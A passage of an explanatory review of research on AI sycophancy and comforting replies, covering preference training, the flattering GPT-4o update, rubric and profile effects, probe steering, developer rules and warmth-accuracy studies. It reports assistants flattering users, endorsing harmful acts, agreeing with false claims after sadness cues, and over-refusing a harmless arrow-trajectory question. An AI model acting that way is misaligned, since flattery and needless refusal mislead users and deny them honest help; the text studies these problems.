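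The Meta study classes this reply as a strong challenge, the lowest score for agreement, but the judge in *ELEPHANT* would almost certainly count it as emotionally validating. A reply can also endorse the user without comforting them, for example by saying only "You were right to do it." Across the model replies to *ELEPHANT*'s advice questions, the correlation between validating the user and accepting the user's framing was 0.00, so comforting replies were no more or less likely than others to go along with the user's view of the problem.

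HH-RLHF allows a more direct comparison, because all three studies used it. In a sample from its "helpful" half, Cheng and colleagues found that 79% of preferred replies accepted the user's framing, against 60% of rejected ones. This fits the preference for agreement that the other two studies found in this dataset. But validation appeared in 4% of both preferred and rejected replies, so these raters showed no preference for comfort. In the requests for personal advice, preferred replies contained more validation than rejected ones but did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. Raters can reward either quality without the other, and what they reward seems to depend on what people were asking about.

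### Comfort at each stage of training

Preference data can show what training might teach, but measuring how much comfort a model learned from it requires comparing the same model before and after preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) does this for three small models whose developers have released a copy from every stage of training. It gives each copy the same 3,027 advice questions from *ELEPHANT* and counts the replies that validate the user. Supervised fine-tuning, in the table, is the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers.

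| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 22.0% | 80.0% | 75.5% | 74.1% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 26.4% | 83.9% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 29.9% | 64.9% | 61.2% | 60.7% |

People comforted the user in 19.3% of their answers to the same questions, and the base models' rates were fairly close to that. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, all three models comforted users in most of their replies. Preference training then lowered the rate in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but raised it by 5.6 points in OLMo 3.

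In the illustration, preference training multiplied the odds of a comforting reply by 7.4. It multiplied them by about 0.8 in SmolLM3, 0.9 in Tülu 3 and 1.6 in OLMo 3. Either the preference data for these models did not favour comfort much, or it also rewarded other qualities that made comforting replies less likely.

Preference training sometimes had a larger effect. On the Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, it raised OLMo 3's rate of validation from 74.0% to 87.6%. This is troubling because comfort is most likely to replace a needed correction for these users. But preference training lowered SmolLM3's rate on the same posts by 9.7 points and Tülu 3's by 4.5. The results from these three models therefore don't suggest that preference training generally increases comfort.

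The size of the rise before preference training is less certain than it appears in the table. Base models often wrote rambling or irrelevant text instead of an answer, and fewer than half of their replies passed a coherence check. Incoherent replies are unlikely to comfort anybody, so they lower the base models' rate of comforting. The later stages don't have this problem, so the finding that preference training added little is more reliable than the exact size of the earlier rise.

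The imitation stage may matter so much partly because it uses more examples. Yang and colleagues estimate that the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training. If a large share of those examples open with sympathy, a model that imitates them will do the same, whether or not any rater preferred it.

Larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizeable portion of the training examples. If raters preferred sympathetic answers from those models, that preference could have reached SmolLM3 through the answers it was trained to copy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this route because the companies don't publish their training data. Their results make preference training an unlikely direct source of comfort in these three models, but don't rule it out as the original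 source. The results may not apply to models many times larger.

### When users' ratings became a reward

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a reward making a commercial assistant more flattering. OpenAI routinely uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT to teach its models, but for this update it made those ratings an additional reward signal. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but adding it weakened the influence of the primary reward signal.

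Weakening one signal matters because training follows the combined score. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 lower than an honest one, and users' ratings score it 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the flattering reply ends up 0.22 behind. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply ends up 0.02 ahead. With β at 0.1, the first mixture cuts the odds of flattery to about a ninth of what they were, and the second raises them by about a fifth. Nobody has to decide to reward flattery for this to happen. (The numbers are invented, and only the mechanism comes from OpenAI's account.)

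A thumbs-up also differs from a crowdworker's choice because it comes from the person the reply has just comforted or corrected. Users give it before they know how the advice turned out. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training, since both relied partly on users' immediate reactions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI had asked its testers to look at tone and style, but not specifically at sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, in which some people receive the new version and others the old one.

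This episode is stronger evidence than the preference collections in some respects, because hundreds of millions of people could use the model and its developer knew what had changed. But the same update also adjusted the model's default personality, which weakens the evidence because nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Rubrics that reward empathy

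Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge's rubrics for admirable values can teach a model to agree when it shouldn't. From values that AI assistants had expressed in real conversations, they selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies.

Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. The researchers did not mention sycophancy in their request, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A developer could approve "supportiveness" as a value without noticing that its rubric rewarded endorsing users'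 views rather than validating their feelings.

The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, with one rubric each. For every prompt, the model wrote several replies, the judge scored them, and training made the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. This method divides each reply's lead over the average by the spread of scores in the group. When the replies are nearly alike, a slight difference in supportiveness can therefore change the model as much as a large difference would in a more varied group.

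After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, and those trained on the opposites in 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 percentage points before rounding. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew steadily during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500.

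The effect is consistent but modest. A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of cases, and rewarding one of these values raised that rate by only about 2 percentage points. The researchers chose these values because they expected them to cause problems. When they picked 20 other values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment shows that a badly written rubric can teach inappropriate agreement, but not how often developers write such rubrics.

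Of the 20 models trained on the opposite of a value, 19 agreed inappropriately less often than the neutral model. The exception was the model trained against empathy. This result comes from a single training run, so it could be chance, but it is consistent with *ELEPHANT*, which found that comfort and agreement vary independently. If so, making a model colder would not reliably make it more honest.

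### What a stored profile adds

Training is not the only source of agreement. In a third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues left the models unchanged and varied only the information that came with the user's message. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that a good reply should not simply accept. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, answered the messages with and without personalisation.

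Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user and not just on a profile being present.

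Earlier conversation also affected inappropriate agreement. A long exchange about mathematics and science reduced it by 1.45 points. Long conversations that revealed something about a person raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when that person was not the user. When a long conversation came between the profile and the message, the two together raised it by 2.42 to 3.53 points, much less than the profile alone did.

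The profile's effect is more than twice as large as the gap between opposite rubrics, but this isn't a fair comparison of which matters more, because one figure comes from 14 finished models and the other from a single small model that the researchers trained briefly. The invented users also had clearer and more consistent preferences than real people do, and the messages were designed to touch on those preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller in ordinary use. Like the rest of their study, the experiment measured agreement, and a profile might have a larger or smaller effect on how warmly a model writes.

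The way users wrote made a larger difference than the profile. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed defensive or signalled that they wanted support, and with 14.0% of messages from users who invited criticism. The claims in the two groups were not identical, so this is not a matched-pair result, but it suggests that models respond to signs in the message itself of what a user wants to hear.

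## Do models misjudge what users want, and what do developers ask for?

Someone who asks "did I mess up?" may want comfort or an honest verdict, and a model has to infer which. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) argues that models soothe and flatter partly because they overestimate how often people want reassurance. Developers also train their models to follow written rules that call for comforting people in some situations, which may be a more direct cause.

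### Asking a model what it assumes

The researchers asked each model to describe three possible "mental models" of the user, give each a probability, and then write its reply. One user, for example, felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding. Llama 3.3 gave a 50% probability that the user was hurt and wanted reassurance that their feelings were normal, 30% that they wanted an explanation, and 20% that they were angry and wanted empathy. The researchers use "assumption" as shorthand for such outputs and don't claim that a model holds beliefs.

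Six models wrote descriptions for 500 messages from each of six collections. Three collections contained personal problems, including the advice questions and Reddit posts from *ELEPHANT*. In these three, "seeking validation" was the most common pair of words in the descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of outputs. For the Reddit posters who had been in the wrong, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with ChatGPT, the most common pair was "creative writing".

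The most common word pair may not reflect the most common guess, because "seeking validation" is a stock phrase, while a model can describe a wish for practical help in dozens of ways, which splits the count. The researchers also had models score what each user wanted on fixed scales from 0 to 1, which avoids this problem. The table gives some of the average scores.

| What the user seems to want | Advice questions | Reddit posters in the wrong | WildChat |
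|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Emotional support | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Information and guidance | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| An objective view | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In both personal collections, the models scored information highest of the four and also scored comfort highly, so they did not treat comfort as a substitute for information. That would fit the way chatbots usually reply, by validating the user's feeling and then giving advice.

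People found many of the guesses reasonable. For 90 messages, annotators saw the descriptions that a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth, chose the best, and rated its accuracy. The descriptions they chose from GPT-4o averaged 4.3 out of 5. Annotators chose the top-ranked description more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with the 33% expected by chance, though the difference was clear only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

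The higher a model scored a user's desire for emotional support, the more validation its reply contained, with an average correlation of 0.62. Some of this correlation could come from the procedure, because a model that has just written that a user wants support may then write a reply to match. Asking for the scores did make some replies more sycophantic.

### Changing the assumption inside a model

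To look for a causal link, Cheng and colleagues worked with the models' internal numbers. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The researchers averaged these lists over a user's message to get a single list, h. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum that predicts one of the scores from h:

> predicted score = v · h + b

Here v is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in which the internal numbers move as the score rises. While the model wrote its reply, the researchers pushed its numbers along that direction:

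> new numbers = old numbers + α × v

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it. The researchers tried values from −4 to 4 on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. An AI judge rated the replies from 1 to 5 for emotional validation, indirectness (vague suggestions in place of clear statements), and acceptance of the user's framing.

Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support raised validation with all seven probes, with a rank correlation of 1.00 each time. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information and guidance lowered validation with all seven of its probes, with correlations between −0.79 and −1.00. With six of those seven, the models also accepted the user's framing less.

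These correlations measure how consistent a change is, not how large it is. A value of 1.00 means that validation rose with every increase in α, even if only slightly. Cheng and colleagues describe the overall change in framing as small, and they found little effect on factual sycophancy, such as agreeing when a user suggests a wrong answer to a trivia question.

The method reduces sycophancy with little damage to the replies. A reward model's score for overall quality fell by at most about 10% across the range of α. Steering with probes trained on sycophancy itself could reduce sycophancy by a similar amount, but it lowered the quality score by more than half in the worst case.

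Strengthening models' assumption that a user wanted an objective view made their replies more indirect, with correlations of 0.89 or higher for six of the seven probes, although the researchers had expected it to reduce sycophancy. It had no reliable effect on validation, and it made models worse at resisting users' factual errors. The researchers suggest that less objective replies are more opinionated and therefore more direct. A model steered towards objectivity may be using the balanced, hedged style in which people write about controversies, which is little help to somebody who needs to hear that they behaved badly. If asking for "an objective opinion" has the same effect, the user could get a vaguer answer that is just as comforting.

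The experiment shows that these internal directions can control how much comfort a reply offers, but it is weaker evidence that a mistaken guess about the user normally causes that comfort. The researchers acknowledge that a direction may capture features of language that merely accompany the guess. If the direction for emotional support partly represents emotional wording, adding it would make a reply more emotional without any guess about the user.

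Two further checks gave mixed results. When the researchers added "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to a message, or the same sentence with "not" in it, the probe scores differed as expected. This held for all but two of the 63 probes across the nine assumptions. But when they steered a model and asked it again what it assumed, its answers shifted reliably in the expected direction for only 17 of 27 probes in the larger model and 15 of 36 in the smaller. A model's stated assumptions about the user are evidently related to what the probe changes, but not the same.

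The models' guesses can also shift over a long conversation. The researchers applied their scales to eight transcripts, each with more than 500 turns, from six people whom chatbots had drawn into harmful delusions. GPT-4o and Gemini gave these users higher scores for wanting support and company as the conversations went on. Llama's scores fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

### What people expect from an AI

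Cheng and colleagues showed crowdworkers a question and asked whether the asker was mainly seeking information, esteem support (such as validation or reassurance) or emotional support. In a separate task, crowdworkers imagined putting the question to an AI system and chose which kind of support they would mainly expect.

For 48 questions that sought reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?", people chose esteem or emotional support in 94% of answers in the first task but only 58% in the AI task. For 50 Reddit posts asking who was in the wrong, the share fell from 68% to 54%. When the researchers reworded the 48 questions to ask openly for an assessment, people chose information about equally often in both tasks (80% and 77%).

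People therefore seem to be asking for something different when they say the same words to a machine. If a model interprets "I didn't mess that up, did I?" as a friend would, it will sometimes comfort someone who wanted to know whether they had made a mistake. Comfort was still the majority choice in the AI task, so a model that guessed comfort for these questions would be right slightly more often than not. The larger problem is comforting everybody, including the 42% or 46% who expected information.

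The two tasks also differed in that one was about what somebody else was seeking and the other was about what the participant would expect to get. People may expect information from an AI because they think it is bad at comforting, but still wish it were better. The researchers note that expectations may not match preferences.

In a cleaner comparison, annotators judged the same texts described either as "a message" or as "a user message to an AI". They thought the writer wanted more information and practical help when the text was described as a message to an AI. This supports part of the claim, but wanting more information doesn't necessarily mean wanting less comfort.

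Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap to models learning from conversations between people, which leads them to apply human expectations to requests meant for a machine. The study did not test this explanation, and earlier results limit how much it can explain. Human advisers comfort people much less often than assistants do, and the base models that Yang and colleagues tested stayed fairly close to the human rate until developers fine-tuned them. Models may learn from human conversation to predict that a user wants reassurance, but post-training seems to determine how often they offer it.

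### What the written rules ask for

Developers also deliberately ask for comfort. In the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) tells its models that a conversation about mental health "begins by acknowledging the user's feelings". It supplies phrases such as "it's completely understandable to feel overwhelmed by the situation" and "It takes a lot of strength to reach out about this". The model should help the user feel heard instead of focusing on "fixing" the problem. OpenAI is thus asking its models to name and validate the user's feelings and offer encouragement, much as in the therapeutic register.

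Under the same passage, the model must avoid unrealistic reassurance, must not treat harmful behaviour as normal, and must not pretend to know what the user is going through. In one example, a user who hates their body asks how to starve without others noticing. The approved reply calls the user's feelings valid but says that starvation and secrecy are unhealthy. In another example, a user says they might kill themselves, and OpenAI rejects a reply about the many great things in life to live for.

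Both of those users are in serious trouble, but the rule applies to all "topics related to mental health", and the two examples don't help a model decide whether that includes a question about a bad week at work. In a separate pair of examples, the right reply depends on whether the user expresses distress. One user says that television newscasters can read their thoughts but shows no distress, and the approved reply calmly asks about times when the broadcast did not match those thoughts. Another user says the same thing and adds that it is stressful. Here the calm reply is rated as having "minor issues" because it ignores the distress.

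OpenAI wants its models to leave ordinary personal decisions to the user. In one example, a user who is no longer sure they like their partner asks whether to break up. The approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when things began to change. OpenAI rejects the blunt answer "Honestly? Yes" because it makes the decision for the user. Leaving the decision to the user is a reasonable way to respect their autonomy when the model knows so little about the relationship. But the judge in *ELEPHANT* could count the approved reply as indirect, which that benchmark treats as a kind of social sycophancy.

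OpenAI wants its models to be a "trusted and firm sounding board" that will respectfully disagree with users rather than flatter them. In February 2025, it had already written that a model should not be "a sponge that doles out praise" (quoted in The Decoder). That rule did not prevent the flattering GPT-4o update two months later. OpenAI states in the Model Spec that its released models don't yet fully reflect the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how well they do.

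Users and developers can override OpenAI's mental-health instructions on comfort by explicitly asking for something else, but nobody can override its rule on reliance, in the section on real-world ties. That rule forbids any relationship that undermines a user's ability or desire to connect with other people. When a user says they feel a little lonely, the model may express sympathy and offer to talk, but it may not write "I wish I could be right there with you to hold you."

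OpenAI has since updated the document, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A December 2025 version added principles for users aged 13 to 17, including encouragement to involve parents and other trusted adults. A version of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and relate to teenagers. The notes on these two updates list no change to the mental-health instructions, although they mention smaller edits.

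Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, guides Claude more by explaining reasons than by giving sample replies. Under the constitution, Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing, and must not flatter them or try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude may support someone who relies on it emotionally, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. It may choose what to emphasize out of compassion, but may not tell even white lies. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, if there are no signs of risk.

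The two companies mostly agree. Both allow warmth, reject flattery and worry about dependence, and neither asks its models to comfort users whenever they ask a personal question. The clearest difference is that OpenAI gives its models comforting sentences to imitate, which could make the models more likely to use stock phrases.

### Training for conversations with distressed users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to improve how it responded to people in distress. The company gave details later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part in the research. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models or advised on the approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations, then used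 them to train the model and measure the results.

The table shows what OpenAI reported for each of the three areas it worked on.

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
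| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence of improvement because they don't depend entirely on OpenAI's own scoring. They covered more than 1,800 replies, though pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The automated scores are less independent because OpenAI also used the guides that define a good reply to help train the model. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so the failure rates don't show how often the model fails in normal use.

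One of OpenAI's sample replies shows how it wanted the model to respond. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model thanks the user for sharing how they feel, then says, "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." It also suggests slow breathing and naming five visible things, mentions a crisis line, and adds, "You are not alone in this conversation." The reply soothes the user and firmly contradicts the belief, which is a good combination for someone in that state.

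In the same period, OpenAI used a router, a system that chooses which model answers, to send conversations showing acute distress to its slower reasoning models. After the October update, it sent some of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, which it said now handled them equally well. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for later models. All of these measures address inadequate replies to people who may be in trouble. The published figures don't show how often the updated model comforted people who were fine.

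### Could this training affect ordinary replies?

Much of the language that annoyed GPT-5.2's users in early 2026, such as advice to take a breath, would suit someone in a panic. Training for emergencies may have affected how the model answered ordinary questions, but no developer has shown this, so what follows is inference.

Because a model uses the same network for every conversation, training it on many replies that open by acknowledging a feeling can affect its other replies too. It may learn to open this way only when a user is in danger, or whenever a message sounds personal. A model with either habit would score well on tests made up of distressed users, so telling the two apart requires tests with calm users.

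Because few messages show signs of suicidal thinking, a model can easily give more crisis-style replies by mistake than to users who need them. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own measurements, comparing them to medical tests for rare diseases, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that about 500 in every million messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model recognises 90% of these and mistakes 1% of all other messages for distress. It would give 450 crisis-style replies that were needed and 9,995 that weren't, so about 96% would be unnecessary. If it mistook only 0.1% of the other messages for distress, the share would still be about 69%. A developer might accept many unnecessary kind words to avoid missing one suicidal user, and that could be the right choice.

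OpenAI has acknowledged a similar problem with another safety behaviour. Its announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant showed how GPT-5.2 had answered a request for help with the trajectory of a long-distance arrow. GPT-5.2 explained at length that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then offered versions for physics lessons or fiction. OpenAI said that it had overdone such refusals and warnings. Caution about distress might affect answers to harmless questions about dating in the same way that caution about weapons affected this one. But OpenAI listed the presumptuous tone as a separate fault and did not attribute it to safety training.

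Other evidence suggests that this training was not the main cause. *ELEPHANT* found high rates of comforting in models that predate the October update, including several from other companies. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT warmer on purpose, which could explain the tone without any spill-over. Some of the tone came from instructions rather than training. OpenAI says it changed GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality on 22 January 2026 by editing the system prompt. Safety training may have added the vocabulary of crisis care to a model that already tended to comfort people, but that is a guess.

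A direct test would put the same few thousand ordinary questions to the versions of GPT-5 Instant from before and after 3 October 2025, using the same system prompt, and count how many of each version's replies calm or reassure the user. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, so it is in the best position to run this test.

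## Does the comforting style help the people who receive it?

People usually say that a model's comforting reply makes them feel heard, often more than a human stranger's reply does. Researchers have also measured two drawbacks. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, although they dispute how much of the loss warmth itself causes. Replies that take the user's side in a quarrel leave people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. The second drawback comes from endorsement, and an assistant can comfort someone without endorsing what they did.

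### Feeling heard by a machine

People who imagined being harassed online felt more heard after GPT-4o's replies than after professionals' replies. Third-party raters also favored AI in Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The 556 participants compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences and rated the AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew who had written each reply.

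In most such experiments, researchers decide which reply each person gets, but Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined being in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were true. In the first study, for example, ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies and research assistants wrote the human ones. Participants then rated the reply on seven-point scales, including how comforted, cared for and validated it made them feel.

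In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for the reply to each. Later they received replies to one or two of the situations, written for them by the source they had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose the human | AI's lead on feeling heard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
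| 2 | 196 students | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | Crisis responders and other writers selected for quality | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 adults online | Strangers online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

(The rating for the first study also covers how empathic the reply seemed.)

People therefore preferred human replies but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they chose, a pattern Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". Neither effect was very strong. Participants still chose AI about four times in ten, and about a quarter of those in the first and fourth studies chose it most of the time. AI's lead in ratings was much smaller when the human replies were carefully selected or when the situations came from participants' own lives.

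Perceived effort may explain part of the ratings. Participants found a reply more empathic when they thought more effort had gone into it, and they thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. They may have meant this literally or answered as if the AI were a person.

The preference for human empathy seems fairly robust. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron said that frequent AI users were not noticeably more willing to choose empathy from AI. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people tend to prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. Wenger suggested in the interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, a situation the card decks did not reproduce.

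These ratings are good evidence that people like the comfort a model gives them, but weaker evidence that it helps them. Participants rated replies immediately after reading them, and nobody checked whether they slept or coped better the next day. They also rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so those who picked AI in a given round may have been more inclined to like its reply. The human replies came from strangers, and a message from a friend might have meant more, even if it was clumsier.

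Researchers asked both the humans and the AI to write caring replies, and no participant compared a comforting AI reply with a plain one. This leaves a larger gap in the evidence on whether assistants should comfort people less. The studies show that AI can match or beat strangers at comforting people, but not how much a user would lose if the assistant left the comfort out.

### Teaching a model to be warm

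Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer style changes what a model tells people. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the facts the same. In their instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they asked GPT-4o to write like someone's "closest and most supportive friend", validate the user's feelings, and offer reassurance and encouragement. These are all features of therapy-style language.

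The researchers then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They gave each original model and its warm copy the same questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models sometimes added comforting language when users had only asked for a fact. When asked whether shop-bought vegetarian food commonly contains hidden meat, the warm Llama-70b began "I'm so glad you reached out with this question" and then answered that many products sometimes do.

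The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised errors by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.43 points. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average for any of the four tasks.)

Adding a sentence about the user changed how many more errors the warm models made than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and it narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

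The paper illustrates this with a user who feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and then agrees that the Earth is flat. If real conversations follow this pattern, warm models are least reliable for the people most likely to want comfort.

The warm models did not seem less capable in general. Four of the five did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge, all five did so in mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only to 6.99 points.

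To test whether any change of style would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Across models and conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than those of the original models to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

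### How much of the loss comes from warmth?

The cold control leaves out a comparison with ordinary replies, which matters because an instruction to be concise and direct might itself protect accuracy. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added this control by training models on the original replies, with no change of tone. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

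Training on the original replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on the test of common falsehoods fell by about 7 points with the original replies and 6 with the warm ones. With either set of replies, accuracy fell by about 7 points on general knowledge and about 5 on medical knowledge. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the short test questions.

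The researchers then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. After this warm training, accuracy on common falsehoods stayed the same in two models and fell by 2 points in the third, and scores on medical knowledge changed by no more than 2 points in any model.

These results weaken the claim that warmth makes a model less accurate, but they don't refute it. The three models tested here each had only about 8 billion parameters, and small models may be easier to damage. In the earlier experiment, the smallest model was also the only one whose general knowledge got worse, and the three models that cold training did not harm much were all larger. Two of Shi and colleagues' tests were also multiple-choice, which gives a model less room to soften or hedge than the open questions Ibrahim and colleagues asked. Nobody has yet trained the larger models on the unaltered replies.

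General damage from retraining also doesn't easily explain the effect of sadness. If retraining had made the model worse at handling any irrelevant sentence in a question, anger and happiness should have widened the gap too.

Researchers can also test warmth with a system prompt, which changes a model's instructions without retraining it. When Ibrahim and colleagues told three of their models to be warm, accuracy often fell, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. Shi and colleagues gave the same kind of instruction to GPT-4o-mini, and its score on general knowledge fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. The scoring may account for some of the drop, because it looked for an exact match, and a chatty reply can contain the right answer without matching it. The same instruction raised a small Llama model's math score from 39% to 65%, so the effect of a warm prompt depends a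 great deal on the model and the task.

Together, the two papers suggest that warmth can reduce accuracy but doesn't have to. The size of the effect is uncertain, especially for today's strongest models, which neither team tested.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem that doesn't depend on warmth training. When they added an emotional sentence before or after factual questions, an unmodified Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. These results come from one small model, but they matter because a user who mentions being upset while asking about a symptom still needs the answer.

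### When the reply takes the user's side

Factual errors are easy to count, but when people ask an assistant about a quarrel, as many do, a bad reply may contain no false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied these conversations in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, then tested how such endorsement affects people.

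The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On *ELEPHANT*'s advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. On the 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

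For the advice questions and the harmful acts, these rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor disapproved. The typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the harmful statements. The 47% therefore means that the models approved of nearly half of the harmful acts on which they took a clear position, not nearly half of all the harmful acts.

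The second step was three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from Reddit, in which the forum had judged the poster wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers set up one version of this model to endorse users about as often as commercial assistants do, and another to disapprove.

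Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table compares the ratings of people who received endorsement with those of people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
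| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

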